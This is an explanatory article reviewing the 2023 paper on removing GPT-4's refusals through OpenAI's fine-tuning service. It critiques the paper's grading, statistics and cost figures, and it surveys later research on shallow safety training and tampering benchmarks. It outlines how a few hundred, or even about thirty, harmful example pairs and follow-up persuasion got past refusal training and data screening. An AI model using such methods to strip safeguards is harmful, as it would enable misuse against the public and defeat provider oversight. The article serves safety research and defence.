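# The paper "Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning"

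## Safety training and OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2023

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, by Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), is a short research paper about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests and was preparing to let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples they chose. The six researchers tested fine-tuning before its general release, in cooperation with OpenAI, and found that after training on 340 examples the model answered about 95% of the harmful requests in their test.

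### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The numbers it learns in training are its weights. In the first, general stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 began with this kind of training, on public data such as internet text and on data that OpenAI had licensed. The company withheld nearly all other details, including the model's size and the make-up of the dataset, citing competition and safety.

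After this stage, a model only continues text. Its training text includes instructions for dangerous things, and it continues a request for such instructions as it would any other passage.

Developers turn such a model into an assistant with further training. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then compared several of the model's answers to the same request and marked the ones they liked better. The team used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers a person would prefer. Finally, the language model produced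 answers, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The finished model, InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 but different weights.

The behavior that RLHF produces is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so any later training that changes the weights can change that behavior too. A provider can also put a filter in front of the model that is separate from these weights.

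OpenAI reported that after RLHF its models still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocent requests. It attributed this partly to vague instructions to the labellers. For GPT-4 it therefore added a second source of reward, using GPT-4 itself with a written rubric to classify each answer as a refusal in the right style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded the model in training for refusing requests for harmful content and for answering requests it knew to be safe. An early version had declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, but a later one gave suggestions along with a health warning.

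OpenAI also engaged more than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to attack the model, and used their findings for further training. From here on, "safety training" means all the training after the first stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI said that users could still draw out bad behaviour, and that providers should therefore also monitor for abuse.

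According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF as after it, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mostly from pre-training. Safety training therefore seems to change what the model does with its knowledge while leaving most of the knowledge in place. Exam scores are only a rough proxy for dangerous knowledge, but OpenAI also published redacted answers in which early versions of GPT-4 complied with dangerous requests that later versions refused. If somebody could undo the refusals without doing other damage, the model would still be able to give dangerous answers.

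### What supervised fine-tuning does

Supervised fine-tuning trains a finished model further on pairs of requests and answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the answers as examples of correct responses that steer the model's behaviour, but the customer who supplies them decides what counts as correct.

Write x for a request and y_1, y_2, y_3 and so on for the tokens of the example answer. Training lowers a number called the loss, whose standard form is

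L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1…y_(t−1))

The expression π(y_t | x, y_1…y_(t−1)) is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of the example answer, given the request x and the answer's earlier tokens. The sum runs over every token of every example answer. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so most of the loss comes from places where the model would have written something else. Since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, L for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, so lowering it is the same as making that answer more probable.

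At each step, the training program computes a small change to each weight it is adjusting that would lower L, then makes those changes. After a few epochs (passes over all the examples), the model gives the example answers a much higher probability than before, and usually does the same for similar answers to similar requests.

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when training raises some, others must fall. One of OpenAI's examples of how the service could be used was a developer who wants a model that always responds in German. Each training step on German answers makes German words more likely and English words less likely, and before long the model replies in German even to requests that were not in the file. Likewise, if the example answers comply with requests the model would have refused, training makes compliance more likely and refusal less likely. The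 loss contains no term that protects earlier training. Experiments are needed to find out how many examples it takes, how far the change spreads to new requests, and what else breaks.

### Three kinds of access

Who can train a model depends on what access they have. Someone who only uses a model sends requests and reads the answers, which doesn't change the weights. The provider can screen both the requests and the answers, or close the account, and a user whose request is refused can do little but reword it.

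In a fine-tuning service, the customer sends in examples and the provider trains a version of the model on them. The provider keeps the new weights on its own machines and charges the customer to use the resulting model, so the customer can change the weights without seeing them. The provider can still inspect the examples before training, test the model afterwards and monitor how the customer uses it.

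Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 2 and, without going through a provider, train it on any data with any loss or alter the weights directly. Nobody else inspects the training examples or can take the altered model back.

The fine-tuning service that Zhan and colleagues tested let customers only upload pairs of requests and answers and set the number of epochs. They could not change the loss function or see the weights. This made the test rather demanding, since an attack that works under these limits needs no special technical control over the training. Researchers had also paid little attention to this kind of access. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, still described the trend of giving end users fine-tuning privileges as "less explored".

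### OpenAI's service and who could use it

OpenAI had for some time offered fine-tuning for its older GPT-3 models, which predated its chat products. In a July 2023 post, *GPT-4 API general availability*, the company said that it was working on "safely enabling" fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, that it expected to offer this later that year, and that it would give priority to people who had fine-tuned the older models.

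GPT-3.5 Turbo came first, on 22 August 2023; SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023) covered the launch the same day. OpenAI presented the service as a way to fix a model's tone, its output format or its language, and said that in early tests a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo had matched or beaten plain GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks. It was cheap. Three epochs over a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. It also caught on: by April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. (OpenAI began to wind the platform down in May 2026.)

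To preserve the model's safety features through fine-tuning, OpenAI said in its launch post that it would screen all training data for examples that conflicted with its safety standards. The data would pass through its Moderation API, an automatic classifier of harmful text, and a second screening system that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI described no test of the fine-tuned model. The scheme therefore relied on the screens catching harmful examples, and on the examples that weaken refusals looking harmful.

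The August post said that fine-tuning for GPT-4 would follow in the fall. On 6 November, OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) announced an "experimental access program" for it. Developers actively fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would get an option to apply as the quality and safety of GPT-4 fine-tuning improved. OpenAI also announced a separate Custom Models programme, in which its own researchers would train a version of GPT-4 for a few selected organisations with very large private datasets. In late 2023, therefore, developers could not simply sign up and fine-tune GPT-4. A later help page, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*, confirms that GPT-4 fine-tuning began as experimental access. On 20 August 2024, OpenAI made fine-tuning generally available for a version of GPT-4o, a newer model.

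Zhan and colleagues got access to GPT-4 fine-tuning through a red-teaming effort before release, in which OpenAI had them attack the product to find its faults. Their paper notes that OpenAI did not yet support fine-tuning GPT-4 directly, so they had to guess its price. Because customers could not yet use the service to remove GPT-4's refusals in November 2023, the immediate danger to the public was smaller than the paper's title might suggest. The result is best read as a warning about a product that OpenAI planned to open to customers.

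### The paper and its question

Five of the paper's six authors, Qiusi Zhan, Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang, worked at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and the sixth, Tatsunori Hashimoto, worked at Stanford. They posted the paper to arXiv on 9 November 2023, three days after OpenAI announced the experimental programme. Siebel School's *GPT-4 developer tool can be exploited for misuse with no easy fix* (2023), a notice from the computer science school where Kang is a professor, pointed readers to a *New Scientist* story about the paper on 4 December. The authors revised the preprint in April 2024. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2024) published it under the same title in June as a short paper at NAACL, the North American computational linguistics conference, in Mexico City.

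In a February 2023 paper on the misuse of language models, Kang, Hashimoto and four colleagues applied standard attacks from computer security to these models. They also examined how much misuse costs, which Kang and Hashimoto examined again in the GPT-4 paper.

In 2023, the team wanted to know whether fine-tuning could remove the refusals of the best models. Two other groups had just done this to weaker ones, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The team also wanted the model to stay useful. Retained usefulness is the share of its score on ordinary ability tests that a model keeps after fine-tuning. It matters because an attacker would gain nothing new from a GPT-4 that answers everything but has become as weak as a free model.

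Zhan and colleagues wrote that one "may expect" the most powerful models to be less susceptible to such an attack, but did not say why. One possible reason is the amount of safety work OpenAI had put into GPT-4, which yielded an 82% improvement over GPT-3.5. But that figure measures how well the model resists harmful requests while its weights are fixed, so it is weak evidence of how well the model resists training.

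OpenAI's November announcement offers a somewhat better reason to expect that GPT-4 would be harder to change through fine-tuning. It said that meaningful improvements took more work with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. This may mean that GPT-4's behaviour was harder to shift, but it is also hard to improve a model at tasks it already does well, and that need not make its habits any firmer. A more capable model might also learn a new pattern from fewer examples, which would make GPT-4 easier to change. The expectation was reasonable, but there was little evidence for it.

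## The experiment and what its numbers support

To test whether GPT-4 would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues collected 598 requests that broke OpenAI's usage policy. Three undergraduate research assistants wrote 78 of them by working through the policy's list of prohibited uses. The other 520 came from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests that another research group released in 2023. The team randomly set aside 59 of the 598 requests for testing.

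For the remaining 539 requests, the team took answers from a version of Llama 2 70B without safety training, a much weaker model than GPT-4. One author read the answers and removed the harmless ones. This left 340 pairs of requests and answers, or 87,743 tokens, which the team submitted to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

The manual filter removed more than a third of the pairs, which means the weaker model often failed to give a harmful answer. The team rightly did not filter the 59 test requests this way, since that would have left out the requests that the weaker model handled badly.

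Using a weaker model to generate the training examples also makes the results easier to interpret. If the fine-tuned GPT-4 can answer a harmful request that the weaker model could not, the content must come from what GPT-4 already knew, and the 340 examples would have changed only its willingness to answer.

### How the team graded the answers

The graders sorted answers into three classes. A fully harmful answer did what the request asked and contained nothing to discourage the user. A partially harmful answer did the same but included some discouragement. The graders classed anything that did not answer the request as not harmful. The team counted fully and partially harmful answers as successes, and the harmful-response rate is the share of test requests that received either kind.

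Counting partially harmful answers is defensible, because a warning does not remove the information that comes with it. But under this count, a model could still answer quite cautiously and score 100%.

The author who filtered the training answers knew what they were and where they came from. For the test, one author generated the answers and another graded them "in a single-blind manner", which presumably means that the grader did not know which model had written which answer. This blinding probably achieved little, because most of the original GPT-4's answers were an identical one-sentence apology that a grader would soon have recognised. Classifying that apology as a refusal takes little judgement. Bias could enter more easily in the grading of the fine-tuned model's answers, where one person had to decide whether a text provided what the request asked for. The paper reports no second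 grader and no measure of agreement.

Measured success rates in this field depend heavily on how answers are graded. Many studies count an attack as successful if the model does not refuse, even when the answer is vague or incoherent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that a simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, compared with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured one group of attacks on three open-weight models in two ways. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when another model scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

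This problem affects Zhan and colleagues' result less than most, because a person read every answer and was supposed to count it only if it gave useful information. But nobody checked whether the instructions were correct or would work, and a fluent model can produce wrong instructions that look right to a reader. The reported 94.9% is therefore best understood as the share of requests that the model answered plausibly.

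### From 4 harmful responses to 56

The original GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each gave harmful responses to 4 of the 59 test requests (6.8%). After fine-tuning, GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 56 of them (94.9%).

The four requests that the original models answered were mild: tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails for a multi-level marketing scheme and for payday loans. Zhan and colleagues considered it unclear whether three of them broke OpenAI's policy. Leaving out all four barely changes the result. The original GPT-4 answered none of the other 55 requests, and the fine-tuned model answered at least 52.

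Fifty-nine is a small number of requests, so it is worth working out how far chance could have moved these rates. The paper gives no error margins. For a rate p measured on n requests, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This formula suits rates near 0 or 100%, where the simpler textbook interval can go below 0 or above 100% (for 56 out of 59, it would reach 100.5%). It gives about 86–98% for the fine-tuned model and 3–16% for the original. The intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the change. The exact figure of 95% is less certain, since a repeat of the test with other requests from the same pool could easily give 90%.

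Drawing the training and test requests from the same pool matters because AdvBench is very repetitive. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 requests are for the same thing. A random draw like the team's would put two or three of these in the test and leave the rest as candidates for training. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared all the AdvBench requests with one another and found that over 45% were near-identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Over 11% were almost exact copies.

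AdvBench supplied 87% of the team's requests, and 57% of all the requests went into the training file. If the filter treated near-copies like any other request, at least a fifth of the test requests probably had a near-copy among the training examples. The test therefore partly measures whether GPT-4 will answer requests almost identical to ones answered in its training examples. Because some test requests also repeat one another, the 59 requests carry less information than 59 independent ones would, and the true uncertainty is somewhat wider than the Wilson intervals.

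An attacker chooses the training examples and would pick ones close to what they want. But an attacker who already has good answers to train on has little need of GPT-4. The more worrying attacker wants answers that weaker models cannot give, and there may be no good training examples for those requests.

### Harder requests and smaller training files

The published version of the paper includes a test that was not in the first preprint. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 further requests meant to draw out more complex and potentially more dangerous answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered 10 of them directly and refused 6. When the team continued the conversation on those 6, the model eventually gave harmful responses to all of them. The original GPT-4 still refused them after the same treatment.

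Ten out of 16 is 62.5%, with a Wilson interval of about 39–82%, clearly lower than the rate on the main test. So the loss of refusals extended beyond the training examples, but it was weaker there. We would expect this drop if overlap between training and test requests had raised the main figure, but the harder requests also differ in subject and severity, so overlap may not be the only reason.

The model answered the 6 remaining requests only when fine-tuning was combined with conversation, which suggests that fine-tuning had made it easier to persuade even where it still refused at first. Zhan and colleagues describe the change as a general "affirmativeness". They also observe that open models did poorly on one of these requests, which fits the idea that the fine-tuned GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge. This evidence is useful but only suggestive, because there were just 16 requests,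 all chosen by the people running the attack, and the paper reports no answers from the original GPT-4 for the 10 easier ones.

To find out how much training data the attack needed, the team also fine-tuned GPT-4 on random subsets of the 340 pairs and tested each model on the same 59 requests. All the models had harmful-response rates close to 100%, including one trained on a tenth of the data, or about 30 examples. The paper's abstract says the attack needs "as few as 340 examples", which overstates the requirement about tenfold by the team's own evidence.

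The model trained on about 30 examples gave more partially harmful answers than the others. So with little training, GPT-4 stopped refusing but still tended to discourage the user, and more examples reduced that tendency too. The extra runs also make it unlikely that the main result came from a single unusual training run. But like the main test, they used the same 59 requests and the same pool, so they cannot show that 30 examples would be enough for the harder requests.

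### What caused the change

Zhan and colleagues compared the fine-tuned GPT-4 with the original. They did not fine-tune another copy on harmless examples, so they could not separate the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of further training. Stanford HAI reported in its policy brief that fine-tuning on several popular harmless datasets also made models answer significantly more harmful requests. The harmful examples probably caused most of the change in GPT-4, but the experiment does not measure how much. The missing comparison does not weaken the evidence that a customer could remove the refusals, but it matters a good deal to a provider who hopes to solve the problem by screening out harmful examples.

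The paper also lacks a comparison of harmful-response rates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The authors set out to test the expectation that the most powerful models would be less susceptible to fine-tuning attacks, and they say they "show the contrary". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 too and report its scores on ability tests, but give no separate harmful-response rate for it. Their evidence shows that GPT-4 was highly susceptible, but not whether it was more or less so than GPT-3.5. With rates this close to 100% at every size of training file they tried, a difference would have been hard to see anyway.

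The paper's title is also more specific than its evidence. It refers to "RLHF protections", but GPT-4's safety training combined RLHF and the rubric-based reward with further supervised examples in areas OpenAI wanted to improve. The team had no access to the weights, or to versions of the model from before and after each stage of training, so they could not tell which part of the safety training had failed, or whether fine-tuning had erased it or only overridden it. The fine-tuned model could still follow instructions and hold a conversation, which RLHF also teaches, so at most the attack removed one part of what RLHF had done.

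### Retained usefulness

The team ran the models on five standard tests before and after fine-tuning. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and AGIEval uses questions from exams written for people. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify which of two things a word in a sentence refers to. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, but the team used only its informativeness score. That score measures whether an answer offers information, regardless of whether it is true.

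| Test | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | Share kept | GPT-3.5 Turbo before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.820 | 0.813 | 99% | 0.690 |
| AGIEval | 0.533 | 0.514 | 96% | 0.392 |
| WinoGrande | 0.851 | 0.821 | 96% | 0.549 |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.35 | 95% | 0.02 |
| TruthfulQA (informativeness) | 0.985 | 0.996 | 101% | 0.956 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model "nearly matches or even outperforms" the original. It did better only on TruthfulQA, where a model that has stopped declining questions should score higher on informativeness almost automatically. It did slightly worse on the other four tests, though without error margins it is hard to know which of these losses are real. The clearest drop was on WinoGrande. Guessing would score 0.5 on that test, so the fine-tuned model kept about 91% of the original's advantage over guessing.

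The GSM8K result should carry very little weight. OpenAI's technical report gives GPT-4 a score of 92.0% on this test, while the team measured 37% before any fine-tuning. Their other baselines are much closer to OpenAI's, which were 86.4% on MMLU and 87.5% on WinoGrande. The GSM8K score was probably low because the model had to answer without writing out its working. OpenAI had let GPT-4 reason step by step, and Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, found that GPT-4 scored 90.9% with written working and 43.8% without it. But GPT-3.5 scored only 2% in the team's test, whereas Deng and colleagues got 28.1% from ChatGPT without working, so there may also have been a fault in how the team asked the questions or extracted the answers.

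Whatever the cause, the original GPT-4 does so badly on this test that it cannot show whether fine-tuning damaged the model's multi-step reasoning. An attacker who wants help with something complicated needs that ability, and training on a few hundred answers from a weaker model might well harm it. The remaining tests are mostly multiple choice, which is quite different from writing a long and accurate set of instructions.

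The team measured only informativeness on TruthfulQA because they expected their models "to not be truthful", so the results don't show whether fine-tuning made the model less truthful. If it did, the model's harmful answers might also be less accurate, and the people grading them by eye would have had trouble noticing.

Still, MMLU and AGIEval are broad tests, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored far above GPT-3.5 on both, so it had clearly kept most of its general knowledge. The paper doesn't report a score for the Llama 2 model that supplied the training answers. An attacker could use that model for free, so its score is needed to judge how much they would gain by fine-tuning GPT-4 instead.

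### The cost estimate

Zhan and colleagues put the total cost of the attack at under $245, including about $180 for preparing the data. The largest item, $135, was their estimate for writing the requests, scaled up from one hour of a research assistant's time at $17 to cover the AdvBench requests as well. AdvBench is free to download, so a real attacker would have paid less. Most of the rest went to outside workers who filtered the answers, at 8 cents per answer.

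The fine-tuning itself accounts for $63.18, a figure based on the team's guess at the training price for GPT-4. They noted that OpenAI charged 30 times as much for generating text with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5 and assumed the same ratio for training. The published paper misprints the GPT-3.5 training price as $0.080 per thousand tokens. The first preprint and OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* both give the correct price of $0.008, which puts the assumed GPT-4 price at $0.24 per thousand tokens.

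At $0.24 per thousand, 87,743 tokens cost $21.06. The stated $63.18 is exactly three times as much, and OpenAI charged for every pass over the data, so the estimate implies three passes. The team's $2.10 figure for GPT-3.5 implies the same number.

Even if the true price of fine-tuning had been ten times the guess, the attack would still have been cheap, at about $630 for fine-tuning and a little over $800 in total. Training on about 30 examples instead of 340 would have cut the fine-tuning cost by roughly nine-tenths. The estimate leaves out the skill and time needed to plan the attack, and it assumes access to GPT-4 fine-tuning.

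### Stated limits and disclosure to OpenAI

The authors list two limitations, both about how far the result extends. They took their training answers from only one model without safety training, so they do not know whether another would have worked better or worse. They also tested only GPT models, although they believe the method would transfer easily to others. The overlap between training and test requests, the missing comparison model and the weak GSM8K baseline do more to limit what the numbers can support, but the limitations section does not mention them.

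Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which had already promised to screen customers' training data. OpenAI responded with what the researchers call "a set of mitigations". When they ran their method again, they found that OpenAI was now filtering out some harmful requests, which made the attack harder. They wrote that the screening was not yet enough to stop it. That remark appears in nearly the same words in the November 2023 preprint and the version published in June 2024, so it probably describes the service in late 2023.

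## Why few examples are enough, and what later tests found

Zhan and colleagues removed most of GPT-4's refusals with 340 training examples. By late 2023 that was no longer very surprising. A month before their preprint, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its harmful-response rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 100 examples raised it to 80.0%. The ten-example run updated Llama's weights only five times.

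This test avoided some of the problems with the GPT-4 experiment. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use, and made sure that none overlapped with the training data. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the team counted only the fives. Using a model as the grader has its own risks, but overlap between the training and test requests can't explain a jump this large.

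In *Shadow Alignment*, also from October, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did much the same to eight open-weight models from five organisations, using 100 examples and one hour on a single graphics processor. The altered models still responded properly to ordinary requests.

Researchers already knew in November 2023 that a few examples could undo safety training. Zhan and colleagues extended this finding to GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, and measured how much of its ability remained.

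### Harmless data also weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers that were not meant to make the models harmful. After one pass over the data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama 2's rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%, respectively. The team suggested the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

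It is unclear how much the harmful content of the 340 examples mattered. If GPT-4 behaved like GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmless training would account for less than half of the change that Zhan and colleagues saw, and the harmful answers for the rest. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, independently reached a similar result on GPT-4 within six weeks of their preprint. But in its paper, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), harmless data alone raised the model's mean harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

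Mixing refusals into the training data helps, but not enough. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning. With one of the harmless datasets, adding 1,000 refusals lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, likewise found that fine-tuning on harmless data lowers safety. It also made the results of safety tests less consistent, so a developer may not learn much from a single test after fine-tuning. They think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know their fine-tuned model has become less safe.

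### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the ten-example study, gives the leading explanation of why so few examples undo so much training. According to the paper, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model learns in its first, general stage of training that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training only has to get the opening right.

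The team checked this on base models, which have had only that first stage and no safety training. Base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers started its answers with a short stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

They then compared safety-trained models with their base models at each position in an answer. For a request x and an answer whose tokens before position t are y_<t, the divergence between the two models is

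D_t = Σ_v π_safe(v | x, y_<t) · log [ π_safe(v | x, y_<t) / π_base(v | x, y_<t) ]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. D_t is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. In an invented example with only two possible next tokens, one starts a refusal and the other starts compliance. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.05, D_t is about 2.9. If later in the answer the two models give some token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, D_t is only 0.02.

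Qi and colleagues measured D_t, the difference between the safety-trained and base models' predictions for each token, along harmful answers to 330 requests. They tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google. D_t was far higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the safety-trained model predicted the next words much as the base model would. D_t doesn't show whether a difference makes the model safer, but the team also had the safety-trained models continue harmful answers that had already begun, and their harmful-response rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

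Ordinary safety training does little to correct this. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. RLHF scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never gets partway into a harmful answer, so the reward model has few such answers to give low scores to.

### Why fine-tuning changes the opening first

Fine-tuning lowers a loss that adds up −log p over the tokens of the example answers, where p is the probability the model gives each token. The numbers below are invented.

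| Token in a harmful example answer | Probability p | Loss, −log p | Push on the token's score, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, where the model would have refused | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| A token in the middle | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| A token the model already expects | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column shows how strongly training raises the token's score, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The opening token has ten times the loss of the middle one but only twice the push, so the losses somewhat exaggerate the difference between them. Still, the opening token has the most to change, and every later token depends on it. If training raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged, the whole harmful answer becomes 500 times more probable.

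When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the resulting changes were largest at the first few token positions. The harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

To test whether the opening really was responsible, they changed the loss to protect it. If r is the probability the new model gives an example token divided by the probability the original model gave it, their method multiplies the usual push at position t by

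w_t = 2 / (1 + r^β_t)

At the start r is 1 and the push is normal. They set β_t to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.1 for later tokens, and a value in between for the first. Once a token has become ten times more probable, only 2% of the push remains if β_t is 2, but 89% remains if it is 0.1. This protection cut the harmful-response rate after the same kind of attack from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama 2, and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Gemma. The models still learned ordinary tasks almost as well, except that Llama 2 scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on grade-school mathematics after training.

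This is good evidence because the effect nearly disappeared when the team changed the supposed cause. A provider can apply the protection because it controls the training, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train them without it.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. They deepened Llama 2's safety training by teaching it to return to a refusal even after beginning a harmful answer. Its harmful-response rate when continuing such beginnings fell from 42–57% to under 5%, but harmful fine-tuning still removed its refusals. Shallow safety training may explain why the attack is so quick, but deeper training did little to protect the model against deliberate changes to its weights.

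### How general is the pattern?

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why safety training mainly affects the start of a response. The base model can already predict the later words of a refusal, so training on them changes it little. The paper proves that if the base model gives every token of a refusal after some position a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε). The gradient measures how much the predictions respond to small changes in the weights, and C limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14C.

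Real text is less predictable than this. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, later tokens had probabilities of around 0.5, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is too loose to rule anything out. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption, in which later tokens are more predictable than early ones. The argument helps explain the pattern but doesn't predict how strong it should be.

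Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also report that safety training mainly changes the model's behaviour at early token positions and leaves later positions close to the base model. How far the changes extend into a response depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard method in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100.

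*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines which words matter for safety, wherever they occur. It identified 50 tokens that a safety-trained Qwen model favoured more than its base model did when responding to harmful requests. Raising the probability of these tokens cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens did not help. Suppressing the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so they seem sufficient but not strictly necessary for refusals. During harmful fine-tuning, the model's confidence in these tokens fell along with its safety.

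Ji and colleagues propose a different explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They treat a model as a compressor of text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. When further training disturbs the model, the smaller an earlier dataset was, the more the model's fit to it worsens. Safety data is much smaller than the pretraining data, so the model loses its safety training and drifts back towards its original behaviour. The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. The theory rests on an assumption about how data is distributed, and the team could not afford to test it over a model's whole training.

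Drift readily explains why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. It less easily explains why protecting five tokens stops an attack almost completely. The two explanations can both be partly right, since one concerns where in an answer the safety training takes effect and the other concerns how easily a model loses it.

Neither implies that the weights contain a separate safety part that a provider could lock. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights, then examined how later fine-tuning changed the weights along them. Those changes made training on mathematics more effective and training on harmful data more harmful. When the team removed changes along these directions from training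 on mixed data, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. The study covers only linear directions, so a more complicated separation remains possible.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cautions that the evidence for shallow safety training fits the models and settings researchers tested, but does not establish that all safety-trained models share this structure or that opening tokens explain every failure. It also calls for replication of the fine-tuning results on other models. The position-by-position measurements come from open-weight models much smaller than GPT-4, so the first-words account remains a plausible guess for GPT-4.

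### TamperBench

If the weakness depended on a few particular models or training methods, broader tests should turn up exceptions. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering, two of which used harmless data, on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. For each model and kind of tampering, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost at most 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

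They graded harmfulness with the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86–0.90. These are average scores, so 0.74 does not mean a model answered 74% of the requests.

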